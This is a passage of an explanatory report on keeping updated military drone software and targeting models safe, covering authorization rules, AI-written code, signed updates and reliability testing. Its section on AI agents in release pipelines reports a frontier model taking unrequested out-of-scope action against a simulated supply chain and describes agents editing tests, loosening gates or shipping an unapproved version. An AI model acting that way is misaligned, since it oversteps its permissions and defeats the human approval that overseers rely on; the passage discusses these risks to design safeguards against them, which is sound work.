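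Two programmes could fully comply with the directive but do very different amounts of work for the same netting update to the same drone. The first might rerun 500 stored images overnight, find no drop in the score, decide that the change isn't substantial and release the new model in the morning. The second might take the drone to a test range for three weeks, park tractors under tarpaulins, bring back the operators from the original trial and send the results to the lawyers. Both could truthfully record that the update went through "appropriate" V&V. The first programme may even be right if soldiers are dying because the old model can't detect the tanks. But an outsider who knows only that both programmes followed the directive can't tell which drone is safer.

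## Who may release an update, and how it is protected on the way

An update that passes every safety test may still lack permission to run on a military network. American forces grant that permission through an authority to operate (ATO), for which a senior "authorizing official" formally accepts the system's security risk. The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes an ATO as permission to put a system on a working network, connect it to other military systems and give users access.

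A first ATO can take six months to three years, and the delay sometimes costs more than $1.5 million per system. FedTech (2025) takes these figures from the *Continuous Authorization to Operate Implementation Playbook* (2025), a guide by ATARC, a non-profit that brings officials and technology firms together. The official judges scans and documents that describe the system on a single date. To keep them accurate, programmes often freeze all updates except fixes for critical security flaws, and ATARC notes that many systems are out of date by the time they are approved. During a six-month freeze, for example, a drone's model could not be updated to recognise new camouflage.

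### Approving the pipeline instead of each release

A continuous authority to operate (cATO) removes most of that waiting. Officials approve the release pipeline and the people who run it, and later releases need no new authorization. The Department of Defense's three-page memorandum *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022) created the arrangement, and the department's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* supplies the details.

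1. The programme starts with an ordinary ATO that has no security findings graded "high" or "very high".
2. Assessors examine the pipeline, the team and the team's working methods. They ask to see each control gate in action. A control gate is an automated check that blocks a release when a result crosses a set limit, for example when a scan finds a serious known flaw in a borrowed component.
3. The programme shows that it can watch its security in near real time and respond to an attack while the attack is under way.
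4. The department's chief information security officer decides. The U.S. Army's *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024) gives the decision on Army systems to the Army's chief information officer.
5. The team can then release software as often as it needs to, provided that each version passes the gates. The approval has no expiry date. Officials can revoke it after a security incident, or if monitoring shows poor security, and the system can then go back to its ordinary ATO.

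A weapon usually needs more than the pipeline's approval. The criteria cite the Forge, a software factory that builds programs for Navy ships. The factory and each ship have their own ATOs, and the two sides need an agreement about sending software to the ship and results back to the factory. The ship's authorizing official therefore has a say, but may have exercised it months earlier, when signing the agreement, and may never look at the particular version being delivered.

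The limits in the gates matter as much as the approval, because anyone who can loosen a limit can let through a version that the pipeline would otherwise have stopped. The U.S. Army's *Army Development, Security, and Operations Pipeline Certification* (2024) allows the authorizing official to adjust these limits to suit the mission and the risk the official will accept, or to delegate that power to a security manager.

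Continuous approval also depends on continuous monitoring, which systems at the tactical edge can't always support. The Army's policy covers software "embedded at the tactical edge" and requires logs from wherever the software runs, so that officials can make decisions in real time. When a drone spends its mission out of contact, officials can get its logs only if it lands, and they must rely on old information until then.

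In September 2025 the Department of War announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace the Risk Management Framework, which it criticised for static checklists and manual work. But a department policy list from July 2026 still included the old framework and the 2022 memorandum, and ExecutiveGov reports that results from tests under a cyber-testing manual issued in 2026 still feed into ATO decisions. The new construct keeps ATOs and is meant to achieve a "constant ATO posture", so continuous approval will probably become more common.

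### An authorized update can still be unsafe

Nearly everything assessors examine for a cATO concerns cyber security: penetration tests, intrusion detection, insider threats, and a list of every software component. They don't have to find out whether a drone can tell a tank from a tractor. The table shows how the usual checks apply to the drone whose engineers retrained its model to detect objects through camouflage netting.

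| Fault in the new version | Would the security checks catch it? |
|---|---|
| A borrowed component has a published security flaw | Yes, if the scanner's list is current |
| An attacker altered the file after the build | Yes, unless the attacker also has the signing keys |
| The model marks tractors under tarpaulins as tanks | No |
| The model is so large that the runtime monitor reacts late | No, unless someone has added a timing test on the drone's own chip |
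| A new menu lets operators skip a step that confirms the target | Probably not, since the menu can be perfectly secure |

The U.S. Army's *Department of the Army Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Cybersecurity Interim Guidance* (2026) applies to drones of 55 pounds or less, except those that collect intelligence. A drone needs no authorization to operate (ATO) if it, its controller and its other attachments never connect to the department's network. This makes sense for network security, because an isolated drone can't infect other systems. But an isolated drone can kill as many people as a connected one, and a unit could apparently load a new targeting model onto it from a stand-alone device without an ATO. The separate rules on autonomous weapons still require a changed weapon to be re-tested.

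A programme has good reason to put safety tests into the same gates. The pipeline could reject any model that marks more than a set share of farm vehicles as targets, or any build that delays the runtime monitor by more than a few milliseconds. A commander told that an update is authorized may assume that somebody has checked how the weapon behaves, even if nobody has.

### The Pentagon's rules for AI-written software

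The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) is the newest rule for release pipelines. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed the instruction on 31 August 2026, and it took effect on 8 September. It covers the whole life of software ranging from programs embedded in weapons to office subscriptions. It exempts software developed with research or prototype money until that software enters acquisition or operational use. Organisations can also apply for exceptions.

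The instruction treats AI-written code as "unverified input", meaning that nobody may assume it is sound because of where it came from. The main duties are these:

- People must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to security or safety.
- Developers remain fully accountable for code that an AI wrote or modified.
- AI-written code, including automated tests, goes through the same or similar review and security testing as code that people write. Reviewers have to look for safety implications, logical errors and subtle bugs as well as security flaws.
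- Each project records the models, versions and significant datasets that it used to generate or test its software.

Harper (2026) points out in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the wording on accountability suggests staff could be held responsible if things go badly. The duty to record which models were used may prove more useful. If engineers learn next year that a version of a coding model tends to mishandle the switch between GPS and backup navigation, they can look up every release it contributed to instead of inspecting everything. However, the instruction doesn't require them to record the prompts or how long the reviewer spent.

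It also leaves "safety-critical" undefined. A programme could use the index in MIL-STD-882E and send every change to software at index 1 or 2 to a human reviewer. It could also count only the firing command as safety-critical, and an AI-written change to the map display could then go out without the special approval.

The wording of the rule on human approval doesn't fit retrained models well. The rule is in a part of the instruction about software development, and the instruction defines software mainly as a series of instructions or statements, which describes code better than model weights. A training run that engineers set up themselves probably doesn't count as an "AI-generated change". If an AI agent chose the images, ran the training and picked the best result, it arguably would. In both cases, another paragraph says the programme must set measurable performance benchmarks for each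 AI-enabled capability, check before deployment that the results are satisfactory, and keep monitoring them in use. The programme sets its own benchmarks, subject to department policy and suitable industry standards.

The instruction also requires the armed services to protect their pipelines as critical infrastructure. Software on the department's networks and systems must have machine-readable evidence of its components, build and security. The requirements for that software must address safety and how to roll it back, with automated validation where feasible. Operational testers are to accept automated results as evidence if these are close enough to real operations.

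Under the instruction, teams should treat testing as continuous rather than as a final gate, and leaders should push decisions down to "the lowest practical level". This is in tension with requiring human approval, which is a gate and will be the slowest one in the pipeline. The instruction also makes the software acquisition pathway, a faster way to buy software, the preferred route. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether that pathway can keep up with systems that depend on changing data and models.

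### Can people review code as fast as machines write it?

The volume of code will grow because the Pentagon wants it to. In February 2026, the Pentagon asked companies for AI coding tools it could deploy across the whole department, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks AI-Enabled Coding Tools*.

Evidence from civilian companies suggests that reviewers fall behind. In *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), Faros AI analysed data from more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams. Developers on teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, but review times rose by 91%. Faros sells tools for measuring software teams, so it has an interest in finding bottlenecks, and teams that adopt AI early may differ in other ways. It is also hard to tell from the figures how many faults the reviewers missed. Still, these increases are consistent with a growing queue for review. The AI tools of mid-2025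 also wrote far less code on their own than today's do.

As a rough estimate, suppose a careful reviewer can check 300 lines of code an hour and can concentrate for four hours a day, for a total of 1,200 lines. An AI agent that submits 20 changes a day of 400 lines each produces 8,000 lines, enough to occupy almost seven reviewers. If only 15% of those lines affect safety-critical functions, one reviewer can check that 15%.

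The Pentagon's rule is workable if programmes keep the safety-critical part of their software small and separate, which is good engineering anyway. But a programme with one reviewer and a growing queue will also be tempted to call fewer functions safety-critical, or to approve changes after a glance. It also matters who classifies the changes, because an agent that both writes the code and labels each change as critical or routine decides which of its own changes a person will see.

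An approver can review a change by comparing how the old and new versions behave, such as which of 2,000 test images the new version labels differently or how its response times have changed. This also works for model weights, where reading the change line by line is useless. A person can look through 40 changed labels in half an hour. But the approver sees only what the tests measure, so someone other than the agent should choose the tests. When an agent writes both a change and its test, the same misunderstanding can end up in both, and the change will pass.

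#### What an AI agent should be able to touch

An AI agent in a release pipeline can do more damage than one that only suggests code. Depending on its permissions, it could edit the tests, relax the release criteria, replace a dataset or send out the update. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a frontier model had taken unrequested, out-of-scope action against a simulated software supply chain. This is a strong reason to require a person to approve releases.

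That approval works as a safeguard only if the agent can't bypass it. A cautious programme would let the agent propose changes but keep the signing key, the gate limits and the final test set out of the agent's reach. The approver should also check that the cryptographic fingerprint of the file about to go out matches that of the tested file, since otherwise an agent could have one version approved and send another. These limits slow the work somewhat, but much less than having a person read everything, because they apply at a few fixed points however much code the agent writes.

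### What NSPM-11 means for a company that sends its own fixes

Many companies expect to update their products themselves. The June 2026 presidential memorandum NSPM-11 limits this for AI that American forces depend on. The White House says agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can block, "disable or degrade, or materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" such a system.

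It isn't clear whether the condition about approval covers the whole list or only "materially modify". If it covers only the last item, a company is barred from having the means to switch a system off, even with permission. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), applies the condition to the whole list, so that no entity may disable, degrade or modify a system without prior approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets the clause the same way and summarises it as no "kill switches". The fact sheet also omits the word "materially", which the memorandum doesn't define. A corrected spelling in a menu is presumably not material, and a new targeting model presumably is, but it's debatable whether a security patch that leaves the drone's behaviour unchanged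 would count.

The clause is about what a company *can* do. Suppose a firm's drones fetch fixes from its server whenever they connect, and install any file with the firm's signature. Even if the firm has always asked the programme office before sending anything, it can still modify the drones without approval, and so can an intruder who takes over the server. Agencies may use "contractual clauses or other means", so some may settle for a written promise. A promise would not stop the intruder, and the clause covers adversaries too.

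A technical solution would be for the drone to require a second signature, from a key that only the government holds. The firm could go on writing the fixes and storing them on its server, but nothing would install until an official had signed. The firm would also need to look at some less obvious powers:

- a licence check that stops the software when a subscription lapses;
- remote settings that change behaviour without a new version, such as the confidence score at which a drone reports a target;
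- an AI model that runs on the firm's own computers, which the firm could replace overnight without sending a file to anyone.

As far as the law allows, agencies must terminate contracts, including subcontracts, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year but must report each waiver to two presidential advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense describes the memorandum as a welcome to every AI company except Anthropic, and notes that a waiver could cover the National Security Agency's use of one of Anthropic's Claude models.

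#### The case for the clause

An army can't plan around a weapon that an outside company could switch off or alter mid-operation, whether through a commercial dispute, a political objection or a mistake. The clause also protects against faults, because an official who has to approve a fix can insist on testing it first. CrowdStrike's customers had no chance to test the file that crashed their machines. The clause also makes the company's key a less tempting target, because a thief can no longer use it to update a whole fleet.

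#### The case against it

Approval takes time, and the people who grant it need to understand what they are approving. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the fleet remains exposed while the update awaits approval. A small programme office may have nobody who can judge a new model, in which case requiring its approval delays the update with very little benefit.

The ban on disabling systems is harder to defend when the company is the first to discover that a weapon is dangerous. Say a firm finds on a Saturday that its latest model confuses ambulances with troop carriers. Under the clause, it may not have the means to stop the drones from using that model. It might not even be able to raise the confidence threshold for reporting targets, because a drone that reports fewer targets is arguably degraded. The firm can only phone the government, and it may not reach anyone with authority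 on a weekend.

The clause seems right about who should decide, since a firm with the power to stop a dangerous drone could also stop every drone if it were careless or compromised. But the clause needs an emergency procedure, which the memorandum doesn't require. A contract could name a duty officer who can approve a fix or a return to the old software at any hour, set a deadline for an answer, and require the firm to report dangerous faults immediately.

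### Keeping forged and outdated software off the machine

Once approved, an update has to reach the right machines unaltered. Uptane (2019), a framework for securing updates to cars and other ground vehicles, assumes that states will attack the update process. It uses several layers of protection so that no single failure should be enough to defeat that process.

#### Signed packages

The developer uses a mathematical function to compute a short fingerprint of the file, and signs the fingerprint with a private key. The drone computes the fingerprint of the file it received and uses the matching public key, which it carries, to check that fingerprint against the signature. Changing a single bit of the file changes the fingerprint, so a forged or damaged file fails the check.

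**A valid signature proves where a file came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the software is safe.** If the retrained model marks tractors as tanks and nobody tests it before signing, every drone will receive the same faulty model with a valid signature.

#### Separate keys for separate roles

If a single key can authorize any update, someone who steals it could compromise the whole fleet. *Designing critical software systems for resilience* (2019), a presentation by HERE, which sold an update service based on Uptane, shows signing roles split among a build server, a quality-assurance team and an approval committee. A military version might require signatures from the build server, the testers and the official who accepts the risk. The drone would then reject a file that the testers had not signed, even if it came from the real build server.

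Suppose a thief has a 1% chance each year of stealing any one key. If the drone requires two keys to accept an update and the thefts are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.01%. The thefts won't be independent if both keys are on the same server or one administrator has access to both.

Uptane also separates keys by how exposed they are. One set signs the software, and its owners can keep it offline. Another belongs to a service called the director, which must stay online to tell each vehicle what to install. An attacker who breaks into the director can send a vehicle the wrong genuine file but can't make it accept a forged one. Uptane's deployment guide explains that vehicle computers can use a faster type of key shared with the director, but this can weaken the separation because the director needs online access to that key, which gives attackers another target.

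#### Protection against replay of an old version

An old update still has a valid signature, so an attacker who has recorded it can send it again and bring back a flaw that engineers have since fixed. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) lists this among the main threats to cars, alongside malicious software and eavesdropping.

The usual defence against an attacker installing an older version is to include a version number in the signed information. A drone that has installed version 12 stores that number and rejects version 10. In a related attack, which Uptane calls a freeze attack, the attacker blocks new updates and keeps telling the vehicle that nothing has changed. An expiry date in the signed information lets the vehicle detect this, because the attacker can't sign a new notice when the old one expires.

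Both defences cause problems for edge assets. After three weeks out of contact, a drone's update information will have expired, and the drone can't tell whether an enemy is blocking the updates or the radio link is down. If the expiry stopped it from flying, an enemy could ground it with a jammer. The defence against replay also conflicts with rollback, since an order to go back to version 10 looks like an attack. Engineers can avoid this conflict by signing the old software again under a new number, so that version 10 returns as version 13. Someone has to prepare that package in advance if the fleet may need it quickly.

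#### The Army's ground vehicles

The US Army has tried this approach on robots. *Secure Software Updates for Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Mott, Mikulski and Pereira, 2022) set out a plan to add secure updates to military robotic vehicles. *Secure Update Process for Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Pereira, Mott and Mikulski, 2023) reported a working system based on a framework from the car industry, probably Uptane, which Mott had helped to design.

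The team planned to demonstrate what the update system could do, and how it withstood possible attacks on the update process, on a robotic MRZR, a light off-road vehicle, in a mock field environment. The paper's abstract gives no results, so it is better evidence that the car industry's method can run on a military vehicle than that it stops a capable attacker. Even a perfect result would show only that updates are delivered securely, and a genuine update could still make the vehicle crash.

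### Limiting the damage from a genuine but faulty update

Signatures don't help when the approved software is defective. Engineers have two common ways to contain the harm without knowing the defect in advance.

#### Staged release

In a staged release, a fleet of 1,000 drones might get an update in three waves: 10 drones, then 100, then the rest. The operators pause after each wave and stop the release if something looks wrong.

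The chance of seeing a fault in the first wave depends on how often the fault appears and how many missions the wave flies. If a fault affects one mission in 50, independently of the others, and 10 drones fly one mission each, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If they fly ten missions each, the chance rises to about 87%. Sending the second wave an hour after the first would add little protection, because the first wave would have flown few missions by then.

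The operators also have to recognise the fault when it happens. A crash is obvious, but a drone that attacks a tractor and reports a tank may be logged as a success. A fault that only appears under enemy jamming won't show up if the first ten drones fly over a training range, so at least some of them need to fly in the conditions the update is meant for. The soldiers who rely on those drones will face more risk than everyone else, and their commander ought to know that.

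Staging an update deliberately creates version skew. For a few days, drones in the same swarm may differ in what they classify as a target or how they divide a search area, so a programme has to test the old and new versions together as well as separately.

#### Two storage slots

Many devices keep two complete copies of their software in separate slots. A drone set up this way runs from slot A while it writes the update to slot B. After checking the signature, it restarts from slot B, preferably on the ground. If the new version fails to start or fails a self-test, the drone restarts from slot A. It marks slot B as good only after a successful test, and keeps the old version in slot A until the next update. A power cut halfway through the installation does no harm, because the drone hasn't changed the software it was running.

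Keeping the old version in a second slot takes roughly twice the storage, which can be a constraint on a cheap drone with a large model. Rolling back can also fail if the new version has changed something that both slots share, for example by rewriting the file of no-strike areas in a format the old version can't read. Testers should therefore try rolling back with real settings and data, not just check that the old software starts.

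The automatic rollback works for faults the drone can detect by itself, such as a camera that stops responding. A drone can't easily detect that its new model mistakes tractors for tanks, because nothing else on board can check the model's output. A person has to notice the error and order the rollback, which is much harder when the drone has no data link.

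## How much testing an updated system needs

The number of tests needed to catch a faulty targeting model before release depends mainly on the failure rate testers want to rule out.

### What a run of clean tests can show

Suppose every mission has the same unknown chance *p* of a dangerous failure, and one mission's result has no effect on the next. The chance that *n* missions in a row all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, testers have to fly enough missions that a drone with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

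(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the condition becomes

*n* ≥ ln(20) / *p*, or roughly 3 / *p*

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean missions needed | Time at 20 missions a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 15 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | nearly 3 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | nearly 290 years |

Suppose a programme releases a new version every week and flies 20 test missions with each. If all 20 pass, the first formula gives an upper bound of about 14% on the failure rate, so a drone that fails about one mission in seven could still get a perfect result. The 95% means that a drone with a 14% failure rate would pass all 20 missions only one time in 20. It is not the probability that the drone's failure rate is below 14%.

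To be likely to pass a long test, a drone must be much more reliable than the target requires. If the target is one failure per 1,000 missions, a drone that just meets it has only a 5% chance of flying 3,000 missions without a failure, and one that is ten times more reliable would still fail at least once about a quarter of the time. If testers see one failure, they need about 4,700 missions in total, with no second failure, to show with the same confidence that the drone meets the target.

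The formula also assumes independent missions. If a team flies all 20 on one afternoon, over the same field and past the same parked vehicles, the missions may all pass for the same reason and provide little more evidence than one. A single clean mission rules out only failure rates above 95%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes how an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent can calculate a cautious bound.

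### The 1993 arguments about very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing alone can't establish very high reliability. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considered a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, a typical requirement for aircraft controls. Its mean time to failure would have to be about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies on test, engineers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

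The two NASA researchers then tried a shortcut, the reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the falling failure rate as engineers remove bugs. For one experimental program, the trend reached the target failure rate with the removal of the 23rd bug, but that bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which expresses a person's uncertainty as probabilities and revises them as evidence arrives. An observer who starts with no useful belief about a program and sees it run for a time *t* without failure should give it only an even chance of running for another *t* without failure. After 20 missions without a failure, the observer should therefore give an even chance that the next 20 all pass,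 and about a 2% chance that the next 1,000 do. A fleet of 1,000 drones would fly that many missions in a day if each drone flew once.

They also showed why fixing bugs has diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, about twelve times as much testing went with less than a fourfold rise in the mean time to failure. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first. The ones that remain take longer to show up, and each one matters less.

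Few people would require a battlefield drone to fail no more than once in a billion missions. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones, because armed forces accept some risk of malfunction in return for protection from the enemy. Testing for a target of 1 in 1,000 is feasible, since a fleet of 1,000 drones can fly 3,000 missions in three days. But someone has to check the result of each mission, and the count starts again with each weekly release. Frequent updates therefore create the same shortage of evidence for ordinary failure rates that the 1993 papers described for extremely low ones.

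### Why testers can't just add the old version's record

If version 11 flew 3,000 clean missions and version 12 has flown 20, the programme can't credit version 12 with 3,020. The formula only works if *p* is the same for every mission, and the update may have changed it. Most changes do little harm, but the old record puts no limit on the harm the next one can do. One wrong sign in the code can turn a drone that almost never fails into one that fails every time. Littlewood and Strigini call the possible damage from a bad fix "unbounded", and say that running the new version for a long time seems to be the only way to be confident in a fix. They add that some large systems reach a point where another fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

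A good record for the release pipeline helps only a little. Suppose the pipeline has produced 18 good releases and no bad ones. If each release is independent and the observer started with no view of the pipeline's reliability, Littlewood and Strigini's formula, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), gives the next release a 19 in 20 chance of being good. A 5% chance of a bad release is high when every drone receives it. The calculation also assumes that the programme knows the earlier 18 were good, and it may not know this if nobody investigated the strikes.

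Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. This excludes the record from before an update. They think the rule is too strict because small changes seldom ruin a system and the earlier experience is still relevant. The same problem can arise without an update. For example, a drone that flew 3,000 missions without incident in summer has not shown the same reliability over snow. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), which studies driverless cars, treats both retraining and a change of season as changes in context.

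### Carrying over part of the evidence

Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements that the assessor can defend. The assessor then reports the worst result that any set of beliefs consistent with those statements could give. Ordinary Bayesian inference would require a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify that much detail.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, applied this method to a new version that people believe is better than the old one. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old version fails on no more than 1 mission in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse than the old. In the worst case, the two doubts never overlap, so both statements hold with a probability of only 89%. The other 11% of the time, the new version might fail on every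 mission. Before any tests, the expected failure rate is therefore

0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.11, or 11%

Clean tests reduce this figure quickly, because a drone that fails every time can't pass even one.

| Clean missions with the new version | Worst-case expected rate if 90% sure it is no worse | If only 50% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 51% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 0.31% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.13% |

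Littlewood and colleagues give the 90% figures for 0, 10 and 1,000 missions, and the rest follow from their formula. The weekly programme with its 20 missions gets an expected rate of 0.31%. An assessor who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would expect about 4.5% after the same tests. (The 14% bound is a different kind of figure, an upper limit rather than an average.)

The improvement comes from what the assessor already believed, so it is only as good as these assumptions:

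- the test missions are independent and resemble real use;
- both versions do the same job in the same environment;
- solid evidence supports the 99% figure for the old version;
- solid evidence supports the 90% figure for the change.

The last assumption is the hardest to defend for a retrained model. Salako and colleagues describe what could support it. If engineers only fixed a known bug, they can look up how often similar fixes have made things worse. If they only added an independent safety monitor, the new system should fail only in cases where the old one also failed. Retraining is neither kind of change, but a programme could count how many of its past retrained models did worse in the field than the ones they replaced. If 4 out of 40 did, 90% is a fair starting estimate of the chance that the next one won't. Most programmes probably have too few releases, or too few investigated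 failures, to do this.

More tests also stop helping at some point. The worst-case rate in this example never falls below 1 in 1,000, however many missions the new version passes, because the assessor never claimed that the old version was better than that. The limit disappears if the assessor can give both versions some chance of being perfect. That assumption may be reasonable for a small reactor-shutdown program, but it's hard to believe for a model that recognises vehicles in smoke.

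Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old version's estimated reliability as the starting belief for the new one, instead of the worst-case method, is too optimistic even when the new version is certain to be better. If the old version was bad enough for tests to catch, the update may have made it just good enough to pass them.

Prior confidence in the design can also reduce the amount of testing needed. In an example from Salako and colleagues, an assessor wants 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 million runs. If the assessor is already 90% sure that the system meets a much stricter goal, 75.5 million runs without a failure are enough, compared with about 300 million without that prior confidence. For a drone with a target of less than one failure in 1,000 missions and a stricter goal of one in 100,000, their formula gives about 755 missions instead of 3,000.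 At 20 missions a week, the tests would still take about 38 weeks.

Under this method, a very long clean record for the old version can, oddly, increase the number of tests the new one needs. If the old version is almost perfect, an update can improve it only slightly but could make it much worse, and the assessor's statements don't rule that out. A programme could avoid this with evidence that links the two versions more closely, such as proof that the change affects only one function.

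*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to calculate the worst-case probability that software will get through a given number of future uses without failing. This is closer to what a commander would want to know.

### Testing one release after another

A 5% chance of accepting a bad version may be tolerable once, but a programme that tests 52 bad versions in a year at that error rate has a 93% chance of accepting at least one. To keep the yearly chance at 5%, the programme could limit each test to about a 0.1% chance of error, but it would then need almost 7,000 failure-free missions per version to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on robots that take part in their own improvement, makes the general point that a bound for one round of updates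 isn't a lifetime guarantee.

Choosing the best of several candidates causes a related problem. Suppose engineers train 50 versions of a model, each of which fails on 10% of missions, and fly 20 missions with each. About six versions will pass every mission by luck. If the engineers release one of them and report its clean record, the record is accurate, but that version still fails on 10% of missions, like the other 49. They need to test the chosen version again on new missions. The same problem arises when engineers test models on a stored set of images. After dozens of rounds in which they keep whichever model scores best, the score partly reflects how well they have fitted the model to those images.

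*Reusing Statistical Guarantees Under Change* (2026) treats statistical validity as a property of an experiment, not of the number it produced. If the original experiment covered a range of confidence thresholds, a programme may be able to move the threshold within that range and rely on the same data. A programme that changes what it measures needs either new data or a proven link to the old data.

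Some programmes may prefer to show only that each version is about as safe as the last. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes such comparisons in its template for systems that change continually. This claim is easier to test because both models can process the same recordings, and testers need to examine only the cases where the outputs differ. But small losses can add up. If each version may miss half a percentage point more targets than the last, ten releases could lose five points while passing every comparison. Testers can prevent this by also comparing every version with a fixed reference.

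### Tracing what a change can affect

Testers would need far less new evidence if they could prove that an update left most of the system the same. Change-impact analysis attempts this by tracing which parts of the system a change could affect. For example, if engineers rewrite the function that plans a drone's route home when its battery is low, the analysis would look for other functions that depend on that route.

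1. They compare the two versions and list every function that differs.
2. They find the functions that use the planner's output, such as the autopilot, and then the functions that use the autopilot's output.
3. They look for less obvious links, such as shared memory, processor time and files.
4. They retest everything the change can reach, and record why it can't reach the rest.

The camera software doesn't use the planner's route, so the old camera tests still count if the chip prevents the planner from writing to the camera's memory or taking its processor time. This works because the designers separated the functions beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini recommend doing this by putting different functions on separate hardware or having the hardware protect each one's memory. The powerful shared computers that AI needs make separation harder. Agirre warns that critical and less critical software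 on such computers can depend on each other in intricate ways, and that engineers have to analyse these dependencies for the final combination of software.

Retraining weakens the analysis at step 2. A neural network calculates its scores by passing an image through layers of multiplication and addition, and the weights that help it detect a tank under netting generally also contribute to its score for an ambulance. An analyst who traces the changed weights to the outputs they affect will usually find that they affect every output. A particular ambulance might score 0.78 as a troop carrier before retraining, just under a reporting threshold of 0.8, and 0.81 afterward, although nobody meant to change how the model scores ambulances.

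An updated model can score higher overall and still fail on cases the old one handled correctly. If the old model labels 9,700 of 10,000 test images correctly and the new one labels 9,750, the new model may have corrected 200 errors and introduced 150. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends running the same regression tests on each generation so that testers notice lost abilities even when the overall score rises. This advice is inferred from failures in earlier systems, and nobody seems to have tested it over several generations of a machine that revises itself.

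Engineers can still limit the analysis at the model's interfaces with other components. An interface contract specifies what one component must provide to another, such as a label, a position and a confidence score within 50 milliseconds. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that an update which keeps the contract may need only local checks, while one that changes the interface may invalidate claims about several other components. It leaves the rules for deciding this to future work. The contract has to cover the meaning of the data as well as its format. If a score of 0.8 meant the model was right 95% of the time before an update and 85% after it, the targeting software will make more mistakes even though the format of the score is the same.

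A more ambitious approach restricts the retraining itself. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) calculates a region of weight values within which a stated property, such as accuracy on an earlier task, provably holds, and then keeps training inside that region. This partly answers the objection that any weight may alter any output, because it limits the combined effect of all the changes. The region must be large enough to leave room to learn, since one containing only the old weights would be safe but allow no update. The proof covers only the specified property. For example, it might guarantee that the drone recognises last year's ambulances about as well as before, but guarantee nothing about ambulances under the new netting.

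*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI models that predict how their surroundings will respond to actions, finds little direct evidence that anyone can automatically re-certify such systems as they keep changing. It also warns that a successful adaptation doesn't show that the system is still safe after the update.

### How a runtime monitor changes the problem

A runtime monitor gives engineers something that can stay the same while the model changes. Suppose the main software makes a dangerous error on 1 mission in 100, and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of those errors. The combined rate is

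1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

Showing that the whole drone fails in no more than 1 in 100,000 missions takes about 300,000 test missions without a failure. Showing that the main software makes an error in no more than 1 in 100 missions takes only 300. But the monitor has to be tested on cases where the main software makes an error, and showing that it misses no more than 1 in 1,000 of them takes about 3,000 cases with no misses. At one error per 100 missions, testers would have to fly 300,000 missions to collect those cases. Testing the two parts separately therefore reduces the testing needed only if testers can create errors deliberately, for example by ordering the drone towards a forbidden area 3,000 times in a simulator, and if those errors are like the ones the software makes by itself.

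Measuring the monitor's failure rate on ordinary missions can make the system look much safer than it is. Suppose the monitor misses a problem on 1 mission in 1,000 overall, but all of these misses fall within the 1% of missions where the main software fails, perhaps because smoke blinds both. The monitor then misses one in ten of the main software's failures. Both fail together on 1 mission in 1,000, a hundred times the rate of 1 in 100,000 found by multiplying their separate failure rates.

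Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed simultaneously far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that using separate teams doesn't solve the problem because some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. A monitor that does a much simpler job with different sensors should have less in common with the main software, but testers still have to measure how much.

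Retraining can also make the monitor's figure out of date, even if the monitor is unchanged, because testers measured it against the old model's errors. Those errors may have been sudden turns that the monitor caught easily, while the new model's errors may be slow drifts that it catches late.

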